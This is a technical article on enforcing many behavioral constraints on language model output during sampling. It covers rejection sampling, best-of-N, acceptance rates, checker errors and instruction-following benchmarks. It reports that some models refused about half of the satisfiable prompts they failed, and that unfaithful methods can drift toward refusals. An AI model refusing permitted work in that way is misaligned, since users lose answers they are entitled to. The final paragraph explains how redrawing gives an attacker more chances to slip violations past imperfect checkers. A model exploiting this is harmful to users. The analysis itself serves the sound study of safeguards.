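# Enforcing many behavioral constraints on a language model's output at inference time

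## Constraints, checkers and the distribution a sampler should produce

Inference-time constraint enforcement makes a language model's output obey stated rules during generation, without changing the model's weights. Some rules are mechanical, such as producing valid JSON or exactly three paragraphs, while others concern behavior, such as not naming any private person or staying in the role of a tutor. A deployed assistant often must follow many rules at once, because the operator's standing instructions, the provider's safety policy and the user's latest formatting request all apply to the same answer.

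Instructions in the prompt and further training both make compliance more likely, but neither guarantees it. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) explain in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that standard fine-tuning never reduces any token's probability to exactly zero, so the model can still produce a forbidden word. Guaranteeing compliance requires a checker that runs alongside the model and tests its output.

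### From next-token probabilities to a target

A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until the draw happens to be a special end marker. An answer y with tokens y₁ to yₙ therefore has the probability

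p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

This is the base distribution. Every factor also depends on the prompt, so if the prompt already lists the rules, p includes any benefit from listing them. The product of the first few factors is the probability that an answer begins with the corresponding prefix.

A constraint is a function cᵢ(y) that equals 1 if the answer meets requirement i and 0 if it does not. With k constraints, the product c₁(y) × … × cₖ(y) equals 1 only when all of them hold. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, a benchmark of conversations that pile up requirements, score models in just this way: one miss and the task fails. The target distribution keeps the valid answers and discards the rest:

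π(y) = p(y) × c₁(y) × … × cₖ(y) / Z.

Here Z is the total probability the base model gives to valid answers. It equals the acceptance rate, the chance that a single unguided draft passes. Suppose the model gives probability 0.4 to answer A and 0.1 to answer B, both valid, and spreads the other 0.5 over invalid answers. Then Z is 0.5, and the target gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, so A is still four times as likely as B. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) distinguish proper conditioning from other ways of producing valid text by whether it keeps these ratios. A method is faithful if its outputs follow π, exactly or within a stated error.

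### Who needs faithful samples

Validity alone is a weak requirement. Kim and colleagues point out that a program that always printed the same valid answer would meet it. They therefore seek the distribution over valid outputs that is closest to the base model's, which is π.

Faithful sampling is most clearly useful for work that needs many different outputs. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fuzzing, which looks for software bugs by feeding a program many automatically generated inputs. The starting inputs must be well formed, or the program rejects them immediately, and they must differ, or they all exercise the same code. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on an XML parser. The fuzzer reached about 7,985 lines of code with inputs from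 the paper's exact sampler, against about 7,115 with inputs from a method that blocks invalid tokens one step at a time and so skews the distribution. An approximate sampler that only converges toward π did nearly as well as the exact one, reaching about 7,965 lines.

Faithfulness can also matter when each question gets a single answer, because the model's preferences among valid answers carry information about which one is right. On a standard test of turning questions into database queries, Parys and colleagues got the right result 57.8% of the time with exact sampling and 52.5% with token blocking. The size of the benefit varies by task. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) corrected the same kind of skew and raised accuracy on database queries from 55.9% to 59.7%, but the correction made no real difference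 when the task was to write a planning agent's goal in formal notation (8.6% before, 8.3% after).

Skew can also go unnoticed. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) calls this "hidden inferential bias". The user of an approximate method generally does not know which valid answers the method can still produce, or how often it produces them. For example, if an assistant must not name private persons, an unfaithful method might satisfy the rule by drifting toward vague answers or refusals. Every output would pass the checker, so the pass rate would not show the skew.

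Many users, however, want one valid answer and do not care what distribution it was drawn from. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li et al., 2025) defines constrained generation as this easier task of producing any valid string to which the model gives nonzero probability. That standard seems right for a mathematical proof or working code, but it is less obviously right for an assistant with millions of users. Each user may see only one answer, but a consistent bias across those answers still biases what the public reads. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) adds a technical argument for sampling by constructing a case in which algorithms designed to find the highest-scoring answer find worse answers than algorithms designed to sample.

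More faithful methods tend to need more computation. Parys and colleagues classify existing methods by faithfulness and efficiency and find that most sacrifice one for the other. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about earlier methods for a narrower class of constraints, those that a finite-state machine can check while reading the text.

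### What a checker can judge, and when

How much a method can do depends on how early in generation its checker can evaluate the output. A draft checker, such as a program's test suite or a second model that judges a letter's overall tone, needs the finished output.

A prefix checker evaluates the beginning of an output. The ideal version, as Botta and colleagues define it, returns 1 exactly when some continuation would satisfy the constraint. In practice, many prefix checkers detect only violations that have already happened, and trained ones return an estimate between 0 and 1. Even the ideal version doesn't measure how likely the model is to write a valid ending. The value function gives that probability, but it takes much more computation.

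At each step, a token checker sorts the whole vocabulary into tokens that may come next and tokens that may not. Lipkin and colleagues require that it forbid a token only if no valid answer continues that way. In their example, no word may exceed five letters, so a space may follow "north" but "ern" may not. A permitted token can still leave the model with no sensible way to continue. If a sentence about the cost of a fixed mortgage has reached "mortg", it has broken no rule, but the model cannot finish the word.

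In principle, any prefix checker can serve as a token checker by testing the text so far with each candidate token appended. But vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, so this can mean 100,000 checks for each token written. For formal grammars, such as the syntax of a programming language, fast algorithms can check the whole vocabulary at once, but there is no such shortcut for checks that run code or call another model.

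Some constraints are inherently hard to judge early, even with better engineering. Pachet and Roy distinguish constraints that a bounded stretch at the start of the text can settle from constraints on the whole text, such as an exact length. One line of code can check an exact length, but computing Z, the total probability of all answers with that length, is in general as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Their proof builds an artificial model that writes m random bits, one for each variable in the formula, then stops if those bits satisfy the formula and writes one more token if they do not. The probability that the output has the shorter length is then the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. This is a worst case, and Z may be easier to compute for ordinary language models, but the proof rules out a general method that computes Z efficiently whenever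 the constraint is quick to check.

### Programs, judges and graded scores

A program returns the same result on the same text every time. A model acting as judge can check requirements that no program captures, such as a persona or an intended audience, but its results are somewhat noisy. Xu and colleagues gave identical responses to three judge models. A tested model's share of fully passed tasks varied by 7.1 percentage points on average depending on the judge. Any two judges agreed on 94–96% of individual items, but much of that agreement is expected by chance because about 90% of items pass under any judge. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance alone would give), was only 0.53 to 0.64.

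The checker is part of the definition of π, so replacing the judge changes the target distribution. A method can sample exactly from π even if π is not the distribution its owner intended, and a "guarantee" on a judged rule means only that this particular judge approved the output.

A judge may also find that an answer only partly satisfies a rule. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for testing such judges, labels each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no", and anyone who wants a hard constraint has to decide whether "partial" counts as a pass. The alternative is to keep the grades, as Loula and colleagues do. They let each signal be any non-negative score and multiply p(y) by the scores, so an answer scoring 2 gains twice the relative weight of an answer scoring 1. Yes-or-no constraints are the special case in which every score is 0 or 1. A graded score excludes an answer only when it is zero,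 so a rule that must never be broken needs a threshold below which the score is set to zero.

### Measuring the distance from the target

Two measures of unfaithfulness recur in this literature. The total variation distance between a method's output distribution q and the target π is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. If it is 0.01, then no property of the answers, whether length or political lean or share of refusals, can appear more than one percentage point too often or too rarely. For separate outcomes it equals half the sum of |q(y) − π(y)|. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages a log ratio instead:

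KL(q‖π) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y) / π(y)).

It is zero when the distributions match, and it changes if q and π trade places.

The earlier target gives A probability 0.8 and B probability 0.2. One flawed sampler returns A and B equally often, and another always returns A.

| | Equal halves | Always A |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| KL(q‖π) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| KL(π‖q) | 0.19 | infinite |

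The sampler that never produces B scores better under total variation and ties under KL(q‖π). Only KL(π‖q) becomes infinite when a sampler gives a valid answer zero probability, so it matters which measure a paper reports. KL divergence also links faithfulness to difficulty, because KL(π‖p) equals −ln Z, so the target lies further from the base model when valid answers are rarer.

In practice, nobody can compute π(y) for real text because Z is unknown. Parys and colleagues instead estimate the divergence between a method's samples and the base distribution p. For a method that returns only valid answers, KL(q‖p) equals KL(q‖π) plus the constant −ln Z. On any one task, both divergences therefore rank such methods the same way, apart from sampling noise, but the absolute value of KL(q‖p) means little.

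### Units of cost

Papers measure computation differently. Botta and colleagues count expected model calls, one per generated token, while Parys and colleagues count generation attempts per valid output. Comparing methods requires three separate counts.

The number of generated tokens includes those that a method later discards. Each verdict on one constraint for one text counts as one checker call. A word count takes almost no computation, but a judge model may need as much as generating a fair amount of text. Loula and colleagues found that even their computationally heavy checks, such as running partial programs, rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, partly because those checks ran only at natural breaks like the end of a statement.

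Sequential steps are token-generation steps that must happen one after another, and they largely determine how long the user waits. Suppose a system generates 100 drafts of 1,000 tokens each and checks every draft against 20 constraints. It needs 1,000 sequential steps if it generates the drafts in parallel and 100,000 if it generates them one at a time. Either way, it generates 100,000 tokens and makes 2,000 checker calls.

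### The running example

An example answer has 20 paragraphs of 50 tokens each, 1,000 tokens in all, and must satisfy 20 constraints. If an unguided draft meets each constraint with probability 0.8, independently of the others, only about 1.2% of drafts meet all 20. Generating and checking one draft requires 1,000 generated tokens, 1,000 sequential steps and 20 checker calls.

The figure of 0.8 is round but realistic. The 14 models that Xu and colleagues tested satisfied individual, deliberately exacting format constraints, such as putting a keyword at an exact word position, 37.5% of the time, and semantic requirements, such as keeping a persona, 90.6% of the time. The independence assumption is more artificial, since following one real rule can make another easier or harder to follow.

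In the local version, each constraint applies to one paragraph. For example, the answer might describe 20 medicines in one paragraph each, and every paragraph must state the medicine's main risk without suggesting a dose. Later text cannot change whether a completed paragraph passes, and each new paragraph passes with probability 0.8 regardless of what the earlier ones contain.

In the global version, each constraint applies to the whole answer. For example, no two paragraphs may contradict each other, or the full text must stay within a given range of words. No verdict is final until the last paragraph is written. A draft from the unguided model fails just as often as in the local version, but a checker that could have caught a local failure after 50 tokens may need all 1,000 to catch a global one.

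## How the acceptance rate falls as constraints are added

The acceptance rate Z determines how many complete drafts a system must generate, on average, before one passes every check. The simplest case is a set of independent constraints, where knowing that a draft meets one rule gives no information about the others. If a draft meets constraint i with probability qᵢ, then

Z = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ,

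and the first valid draft arrives after 1/Z draws on average. In the running example all 20 constraints have q = 0.8, so Z is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115. A valid answer takes about 87 drafts, or 87,000 generated tokens. Each further constraint at 0.8 multiplies that cost by 1.25, so three more nearly double it. With 50 such constraints the expected number of drafts is about 70,000.

| Constraints | Pass rate of each | Z | Expected drafts | −ln Z |
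|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.0115 | 87 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.000014 | 70,000 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

A long list of rules therefore does not by itself require many drafts. When pass rates are high, Z is close to e⁻ᵛ, where v is the average number of violations per draft. One hundred constraints with pass rates of 99% and twenty with pass rates of 95% both average one violation per draft, and both require a little under three drafts on average to get a valid one. The running example averages four violations per draft. To keep half of all drafts valid, 20 constraints need a pass rate of 96.6% each, and 100 constraints need 99.3%.

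A single constraint that only a tenth of drafts meet multiplies the number of drafts needed by ten, however reliably the other nineteen are met. The mix of constraints matters just as much. At the average rates that Xu and colleagues measured, twenty independent semantic constraints (90.6% each) would need about 7 drafts, while twenty exacting format constraints (37.5% each) would need more than 300 million.

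### Costs multiply, divergences add

The last column of the table is also the divergence KL(π‖p). The two are equal because the ratio π(y)/p(y) is 1/Z for every valid answer, and invalid answers contribute nothing. For independent constraints, the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

KL(π‖p) = −ln Z = −ln q₁ − ln q₂ − … − ln qₖ.

Each constraint that the base model satisfies with probability 0.8 adds 0.22 to the divergence between the target distribution and the base model, so the divergence grows linearly with the number of constraints. Redrawing blindly until a draft satisfies every constraint takes, on average, e raised to the total divergence drafts, a number that grows exponentially as constraints are added.

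Any method that returns only valid answers diverges from the base model by at least this much, because π is the closest valid distribution to the base model. A method can sometimes avoid the exponential growth in computation, for instance when a checker can reject a draft before it is complete.

### Correlation, conflict and contradiction

Real constraints are rarely independent, so the general formula replaces each qᵢ with the probability that a draft meets constraint i given that it already meets constraints 1 to i − 1. These conditional rates can differ greatly from the individual ones. With 20 constraints at 0.8 each, Z can be anywhere from 0, if every draft violates at least one constraint, to 0.8, if the same fifth of drafts violates all of them.

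Suppose the 20 constraints form ten independent pairs. If the two rules in each pair always pass or fail together, Z is 0.8¹⁰ and the expected number of drafts falls from 87 to about 9. This can happen with "use exactly five sentences" and "start five sentences, and no more, with the letters of a given word" if the model's only trouble is counting. If the two rules in each pair never fail on the same draft, each pair holds only 60% of the time, so Z is 0.6¹⁰ and the expected number of drafts rises to about 165. Conflicting rules can behave this way, such as a rule to list every side effect and a rule to stay brief, because text that helps satisfy one makes the other harder to satisfy.

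When rules contradict each other, the acceptance rate Z is zero. For example, no answer can have both at most 50 words and at least 150, so −ln Z is infinite and no amount of sampling will produce an acceptable answer. The target distribution doesn't exist until someone drops one of the rules or ranks them.

The usual measure of pairwise dependence is the phi coefficient φ, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. For two constraints,

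Z = q₁q₂ + φ √(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)).

When two constraints each have a pass rate of 0.8, a φ of 0.067 raises the share of drafts that meet both only from 0.640 to 0.651. Over many constraints, the same small correlation can have a large effect. Suppose some drafts are better than others, so that each draft has its own pass rate, drawn from a beta distribution (which covers values between 0 and 1) with mean 0.8. If the spread gives every pair of constraints a φ of 0.067, about 6.5% of drafts meet all 20 constraints. Finding one then takes about 15 drafts on average, compared with 87 if the constraints were independent.

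### A benchmark with one to twelve constraints

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write short texts that met 1 to 12 constraints at once. The constraints came from 36 types, including an exact word count, a forbidden letter and sentences in alphabetical order. Programs made all 369,753 checks, without a judge model. The results below exclude about 55,600 checks from prompts that were deliberately impossible to satisfy.

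The average pass rate of a single constraint fell smoothly with their number k:

r(k) = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹.

Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. Each additional constraint lowers the average rate by about 8% of its value, so qᵢ depends on the number of constraints as well as on the rule itself. Joint success fell much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve. It dropped below half at seven constraints for the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

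As constraints were added, pass rates for structural constraints, such as exact word or sentence counts, fell from their original level about twice as fast as those for lexical constraints. Avoiding one given word became hardly any more difficult. Vasileva found that pass rates fell fastest for rules that models often narrowly missed, for example by writing 48 words when the rule required 50. Such rules require the model to keep track of something throughout the text.

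These percentages are closely related to Z but don't estimate it directly. The main tests ran at temperature zero, where the model always takes its most probable next token. The 5.7% is therefore the share of prompts whose one greedy answer passed, whereas Z applies to random drafts for a single prompt.

### Why 41% to the eighth power is not 5.7%

With eight constraints, the average pass rate per constraint was about 41%. Raising 0.41 to the eighth power gives 0.08%, roughly one-seventieth of the joint success that Vasileva observed. Part of the gap comes from averaging over models with different pass rates. If one model independently meets each constraint 80% of the time and another never meets any, their average rate is 40%, and 0.4⁸ is 0.07%. But the first model meets all eight constraints 16.8% of the time, so the average joint success is 8.4%.

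This explains only part of the discrepancy. At eight constraints, pass rates ranged from 12.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80.2% for GPT-5.5. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, three quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5. That is well above 0.08% but only about a quarter of 5.7%.

Differences in difficulty between constraints could help explain the rest only if easy constraints tended to appear together. If the benchmark drew sets of eight uniformly from a fixed pool, the average product of their pass rates could not exceed the eighth power of the average rate, by Maclaurin's inequality. Vasileva's screening for compatible combinations could have caused some of this grouping, since it rejected about 82% of candidate sets of eight.

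The other likely explanation is that a response that meets one constraint is more likely to meet the others. There is evidence of this even within single models. GPT-5.5 passed at least half of its prompts with six constraints, but its average pass rate per constraint there was 85.8%, which would give only 40% (0.858⁶) if it met each constraint independently. Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus passed at least half of its prompts with five constraints, where the same calculation gives 33%.

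Such clusters could have several causes. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, and a refusal tends to break many rules at once. Some models left out the tags that marked their final answer, so the checkers also evaluated their reasoning. An answer with the wrong number of sentences can break every rule that depends on sentence count.

Vasileva nonetheless describes failures as nearly independent, because the average φ between pairs of constraints was only 0.067 and more than half of the pairs lay within 0.05 of zero. That is fair for pairs, but small correlations add up over eight constraints. Suppose each model's responses vary in quality according to a beta distribution whose mean is the model's own pass rate, as in the earlier calculation for 20 constraints. A φ of 0.067 then raises the predicted joint success rate from 1.5% to about 2.7%. This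 calculation is rough because it gives every pair the same correlation, but it shows that the product law can be wrong by a large factor even when failures are nearly independent.

A separate comparison in the paper is less informative. Joint success exceeded an independence baseline by 26 percentage points with one constraint and by 1 point with twelve. A single constraint has nothing to correlate with, so the 26-point gap must come from the baseline. It probably arises because the baseline uses pass rates averaged over all numbers of constraints, which are too low when there are few constraints.

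### Longer lists, code and newer models

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on lists of 10 to 160 rules. Every list contained the same five rules, such as a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or forbade particular words. Each model wrote 160 responses at each list length, at its provider's default temperature, so these figures come closer to an average of Z over prompts.

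| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 11.9% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |

*Share of responses that met every rule, from Eliav's results.*

The acceptance rate falls faster than it would if the pass rate per rule stayed fixed. Claude Sonnet 5's result for ten rules implies a pass rate of 99.4% per rule, and at that rate it would have met all 40 rules 77% of the time. It did so 23.8% of the time, which implies 96.5% per rule. The per-rule rate fell even though longer lists contained a larger share of simple word rules. Eliav also varied the list's format and its place in the prompt, but neither change prevented the collapse at 80 rules.

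With no successes in 160 responses, the average acceptance rate is probably below 2%, or more than 50 drafts per valid answer if every prompt is equally hard. Valid answers may still have been possible, but the sample is too small to show whether finding one would take 100 drafts or 100 million.

Acceptance rates for code fall in a similar way over shorter lists of constraints. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added up to five style and structure rules to programming problems and tested 31 models. On everyday programming tasks, Claude 4 Opus met one rule 88.8% of the time and all five 46.8% of the time, while raising the one-rule rate to the fifth power gives 55%. On contest problems, GPT-5 fell from 82.2% to 41.0%, slightly above the 37% that the same calculation gives. The product law is a rough guide at five rules, with errors in both directions.

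Giving the model the rules one at a time, with a revision after each, raised average joint success by 3 to 4.5 points on everyday tasks and about 8 points on contest problems. The revisions also broke more working code. On everyday tasks with five rules, the share of programs that passed their tests fell by an average of 9.3%, compared with 5.8% when the model received all the rules together.

The acceptance rate can be negligible even when a model scores well on each rule. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini lists of word replacements to apply to meaningless text. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 or 38 rules. But one rule can apply many times in a text. If a text needs 200 replacements and each succeeds independently 95% of the time, the whole text is correct about once in 28,500 attempts.

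More natural requirements can be much easier to satisfy together. In a review of earlier benchmarks, Kutomanov reports that GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of expert-written dialogues, each with up to 20 criteria. However, a model judged whether the criteria were met, and such judgments can be lenient. On another benchmark, built from the long instructions of real agent applications, the best model fully complied less than 30% of the time.

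All of these models predate autumn 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to the pass rates of the strongest current systems. With higher pass rates, the acceptance rate would still collapse, but at longer lists of constraints, as the first table shows.

### Interference or accumulation

Vasileva attributes the collapse to the accumulation of many small, mostly unrelated risks of failure. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, instead emphasize interference between particular instructions. They drew random lists of up to 20 instructions from a pool of 22 and measured the share that each model followed. That share was about 96% with one instruction, but with twenty it fell to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

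Obeying one instruction can break several others. In one example, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and obeyed the one that required valid JSON, a strict data format, which caused it to break four others that required a summary line, a short title, a section heading and all-lowercase text. Of the 231 possible pairs of instructions in the whole pool, 15 were contradictory, and nine of those involved JSON.

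Anand and Chattaraj chose not to screen their lists for feasibility because real prompts aren't screened either. Any set that avoids all 15 contradictions must leave out at least four of the 22 instructions, so every list of 20 contains a contradiction and has a Z of exactly zero. If these contradictions were the only obstacle, a model could still follow at least 16 of the 20 instructions, or 80%, so most of the measured decline must have another cause.

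Anand and Chattaraj count about 12% of the pairs that a model could satisfy as conflicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figure is shaky because it falls outside the paper's own 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 42 pairs that did better than expected, compared with 26 conflicts between compatible instructions. GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicts of the three models but the worst collapse, which Anand and Chattaraj attribute to accumulation.

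The two papers also measure different things. Anand and Chattaraj compare how often a model follows two instructions together with the product of its rates when each appears alone. Vasileva tests whether failures coincide when the instructions are part of the same long list. Suppose two rules each hold 90% of the time alone but 60% of the time when both are present, and their failures are independent. Vasileva's φ would be zero, but Anand and Chattaraj's measure would show a large conflict, because the joint rate is 36% instead of the expected 81%. Vasileva also removed contradictory combinations before testing, so that benchmark could not show the conflicts that matter most in unscreened prompts.

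Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) separate the two effects experimentally in *When Instructions Multiply*. They gave models up to ten compatible writing instructions, or up to six coding-style instructions, and predicted how often a model would follow all of them by multiplying the success rates for the individual instructions. For ten writing instructions, the prediction was off by an average of 34 percentage points when each rate was measured with that instruction alone, but by only 2 points when it was measured with the other nine present. For six coding instructions, the errors were 31 points and 1 point.

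The acceptance rate therefore fell mostly because the models followed each individual instruction less often, and it was roughly the product of these lower individual rates. Some of these drops were large. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept lines of code within a length limit 99% of the time when that was the only instruction, but 20% of the time alongside five others. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 97% to 2%.

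An average error of 2 points is less reassuring when estimating how many drafts are needed. If the true Z is 2% and the prediction is 0.1%, the error is under 2 points, but the prediction implies 1,000 drafts on average when the true figure is 50. Results from short lists also predict results for long ones poorly. When Harada and colleagues fitted a curve to lists of up to five instructions, its prediction for ten was off by 15 points on average. With data for up to nine, the error was 3 points.

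Accumulation under load seems to be the better general explanation when the rules are compatible, and specific conflicts matter more when nobody has screened the list. A deployed assistant can easily have an unscreened list, because the parties that set its rules may not see one another's. Estimating Z for such an assistant requires drafts written under the complete list and a strict checker. In Harada and colleagues' test with ten instructions, GPT-4o as judge passed 65.7% of the answers, while programs passed 21.3%. At those rates, a valid answer would take an average of about 1.5 drafts under the GPT-4o judge and 4.7 under the programs.

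### Retries, corrections and rewritten prompts

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. Asking the model to plan before writing did no better than a control with the same token budget. The larger budget itself helped one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose joint success then fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three. Part of that model's original decline therefore came from running out of tokens.

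In the self-correction test, each model was asked to check and revise its own answer. Joint success did not change for Claude 4.7 Opus, rose by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The best-of-5 test counted a prompt as solved if any of five answers met all the constraints. Where either method helped, joint success still collapsed after only one or two more constraints.

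Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the prompt by grouping the instructions into a checklist, merging overlapping ones and noting which should win in a conflict. On lists of 8 to 20 instructions, the share of instructions followed rose by 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no reliable change for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rewriting the prompt this way changes the base distribution and therefore the target.

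The best-of-5 result is the most relevant to redrawing. If every prompt had the same acceptance rate Z, five draws would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − Z)⁵, which is up to 53 percentage points higher than for one draw. The largest gains for the three models were 22 to 24 points. The five answers to each prompt nearly all differed in wording, but they tended to fail together.

Wide variation between prompts in Z, the chance that a draft is valid, would produce this pattern. Such variation also means that redrawing takes more drafts than the average Z suggests. Suppose half of all prompts have a Z of 0.39 and the other half a Z of 0.01. The easy prompts need about 2.6 drafts per valid answer and the hard ones 100, for an average of 51, whereas the average Z of 0.2 suggests five.

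## Filtering and redrawing complete outputs

The simplest way to enforce a list of constraints is to let the model finish a draft and then run the checkers on it. This works for any constraint that can be checked on finished text. It needs only the model's text, so it also works through a commercial interface that hides token probabilities. Local and global constraints take the same effort to check, because every checker runs on a complete draft.

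### Refusing, redrawing and giving up

A system that filters once generates a single draft and returns it if it passes, or a refusal if it doesn't. The user receives a draw from the target distribution π with probability Z and a refusal with probability 1 − Z. Each request requires only one draft, which is hard to improve on when nearly every draft is valid. In the running example, where Z is 0.0115, 98.8% of requests would end in a refusal.

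Rejection sampling redraws until a draft passes. For a particular valid answer y to come out on draft n, the first n − 1 drafts must fail and the next must be y, which has probability (1 − Z)ⁿ⁻¹ p(y). Adding up over every n gives

p(y) × (1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …) = p(y) / Z = π(y).

Unlimited redrawing is therefore exact if the checkers are right and every draft is an independent sample from the base distribution. Common settings that cut off unlikely tokens change that distribution, so the result is exact only for the altered version. Kim and colleagues sampled without such settings for this reason.

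The number of drafts in the running example varies widely around its average of 87. Half of all requests need 60 drafts or fewer, but one in twenty needs about 260 or more, and one in a hundred needs about 400 or more. A real system has to stop after some limit of N drafts, and it fails with probability (1 − Z)ᴺ.

A limit on the number of drafts does not skew which answers are returned. The probability above can be rewritten as (1 − Z)ⁿ⁻¹Z × π(y), so the number of drafts a request needed is independent of which answer it got. A limit on seconds or tokens favors short answers, because long ones are more likely to hit it. Returning whichever valid draft finishes first in a parallel batch also favors short answers. In a parallel batch, numbering the drafts in advance and returning the lowest-numbered valid one avoids this bias.

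Generating drafts in parallel takes less time than generating them one at a time, but uses more tokens. In the running example, generating 400 drafts at once succeeds 99% of the time, and takes 400,000 tokens but only 1,000 sequential steps. Generating up to 400 drafts one at a time, stopping at the first that passes, takes an average of about 86,000 tokens and as many sequential steps.

Refusals still fall mostly on hard prompts, even though each answer is a faithful sample for its own prompt. In the earlier example, half of all prompts have a Z of 0.39 and half have a Z of 0.01. A system limited to five drafts answers 92% of the easy prompts and 5% of the hard ones.

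### Best-of-N and the summed score

Best-of-N always generates N drafts, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. With yes-or-no checkers, a natural score is the number of constraints met. Let Fₛ be the probability that a draft meets at most s constraints. The returned draft meets exactly s constraints with probability Fₛᴺ − Fₛ₋₁ᴺ. If the system breaks ties at random, drafts with the same score keep their relative probabilities under the model.

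If at least one draft in the batch meets all 20 constraints, best-of-N returns a draw from π. Otherwise, it returns a draft that narrowly fails. With 100 drafts in the running example, the returned draft meets all 20 constraints 69% of the time and 19 of them 31% of the time, and it almost never meets fewer.

| Procedure | What the user receives | Average drafts | Chance of no valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
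| Filter once | A draw from π or a refusal | 1 | 1 − Z (98.8%) |
| Redraw without limit | A draw from π | 1/Z (87) | 0 |
| Redraw up to N drafts | A draw from π or a refusal | (1 − (1 − Z)ᴺ)/Z (60) | (1 − Z)ᴺ (31%) |
| Best-of-N, counting rules met | A draw from π or a near miss | N (100) | (1 − Z)ᴺ (31%) |

*Values in parentheses are for the running example, with N = 100.*

Returning an output that breaks only a formatting rule is often better than refusing, but returning one that breaks the rule against naming private persons is worse. A simple count of broken rules does not distinguish between these cases.

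Graded scores can do more damage, because an invalid draft can outscore a valid one from the same batch. Suppose 20 checkers each give a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the pass mark. Draft A scores 0.6 on every rule, so it is valid and totals 12. Draft B scores 0.9 on nineteen rules and 0 on the rule about private persons, for a total of 17.1. Best-of-N returns draft B. In this example, draft A would win only if the privacy rule's weight exceeded 9.5, and the necessary weight depends on how the other scores vary.

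A safer design discards every draft that fails any rule and uses the sum only to rank the rest. Ranking moves the output distribution away from π, but for the best of M valid drafts, the KL divergence from π is at most ln M − (M − 1)/M. This bound holds because the chosen draft's score quantile u has density M uᴹ⁻¹ when there are no ties. For four valid drafts, the bound is about 0.64 nats. In the running example, finding four valid drafts takes about 347 attempts.

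### When checkers make mistakes

Real checkers sometimes flag clean drafts and sometimes miss violations, and both errors become more common as checkers are added. If each of 20 checkers wrongly flags 1% of clean drafts, independently of the others, a clean draft passes all of them with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so the system rejects 18% of its clean drafts. Keeping that loss to 1% would require each checker to wrongly flag only about one clean draft in 2,000. The loss is smaller if the checkers tend to flag the same drafts.

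When checkers wrongly flag a valid draft, a system that filters once refuses a request it should have answered. A system that redraws must generate more drafts, which raises the average in the running example from 87 to 106. These errors can also skew the output. If the checkers flag a valid answer y with probability f(y), redrawing returns valid answers in proportion to p(y)(1 − f(y)). This leaves π unchanged if f(y) is the same for every valid answer. But a checker that flags any text containing "overdose" also rejects valid answers that use the word to warn against one, however many times the system redraws.

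Missed violations are harder to notice. Suppose each checker misses 5% of the drafts that break its rule and makes no other errors. In the running example, a draft passes one checker with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81, and all 20 with probability 0.81²⁰, or 1.48%. Only 1.15% of drafts are valid, so 22% of the accepted drafts break at least one rule. The checkers together catch 99.7% of invalid drafts, but valid drafts are so rare that the few invalid ones missed make up a large share of those accepted.

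Redrawing then greatly increases the number of violations that reach users. A system that filters once refuses 98.5% of requests and answers 0.33% with an undetected violation. A system that redraws until a draft passes answers 22% with an undetected violation, about 68 times as many, because each redraw is another chance for an invalid draft to pass the filter. If an attacker has written the prompt so that violations are likely and hard to detect, automatic redrawing gives the attacker extra attempts.

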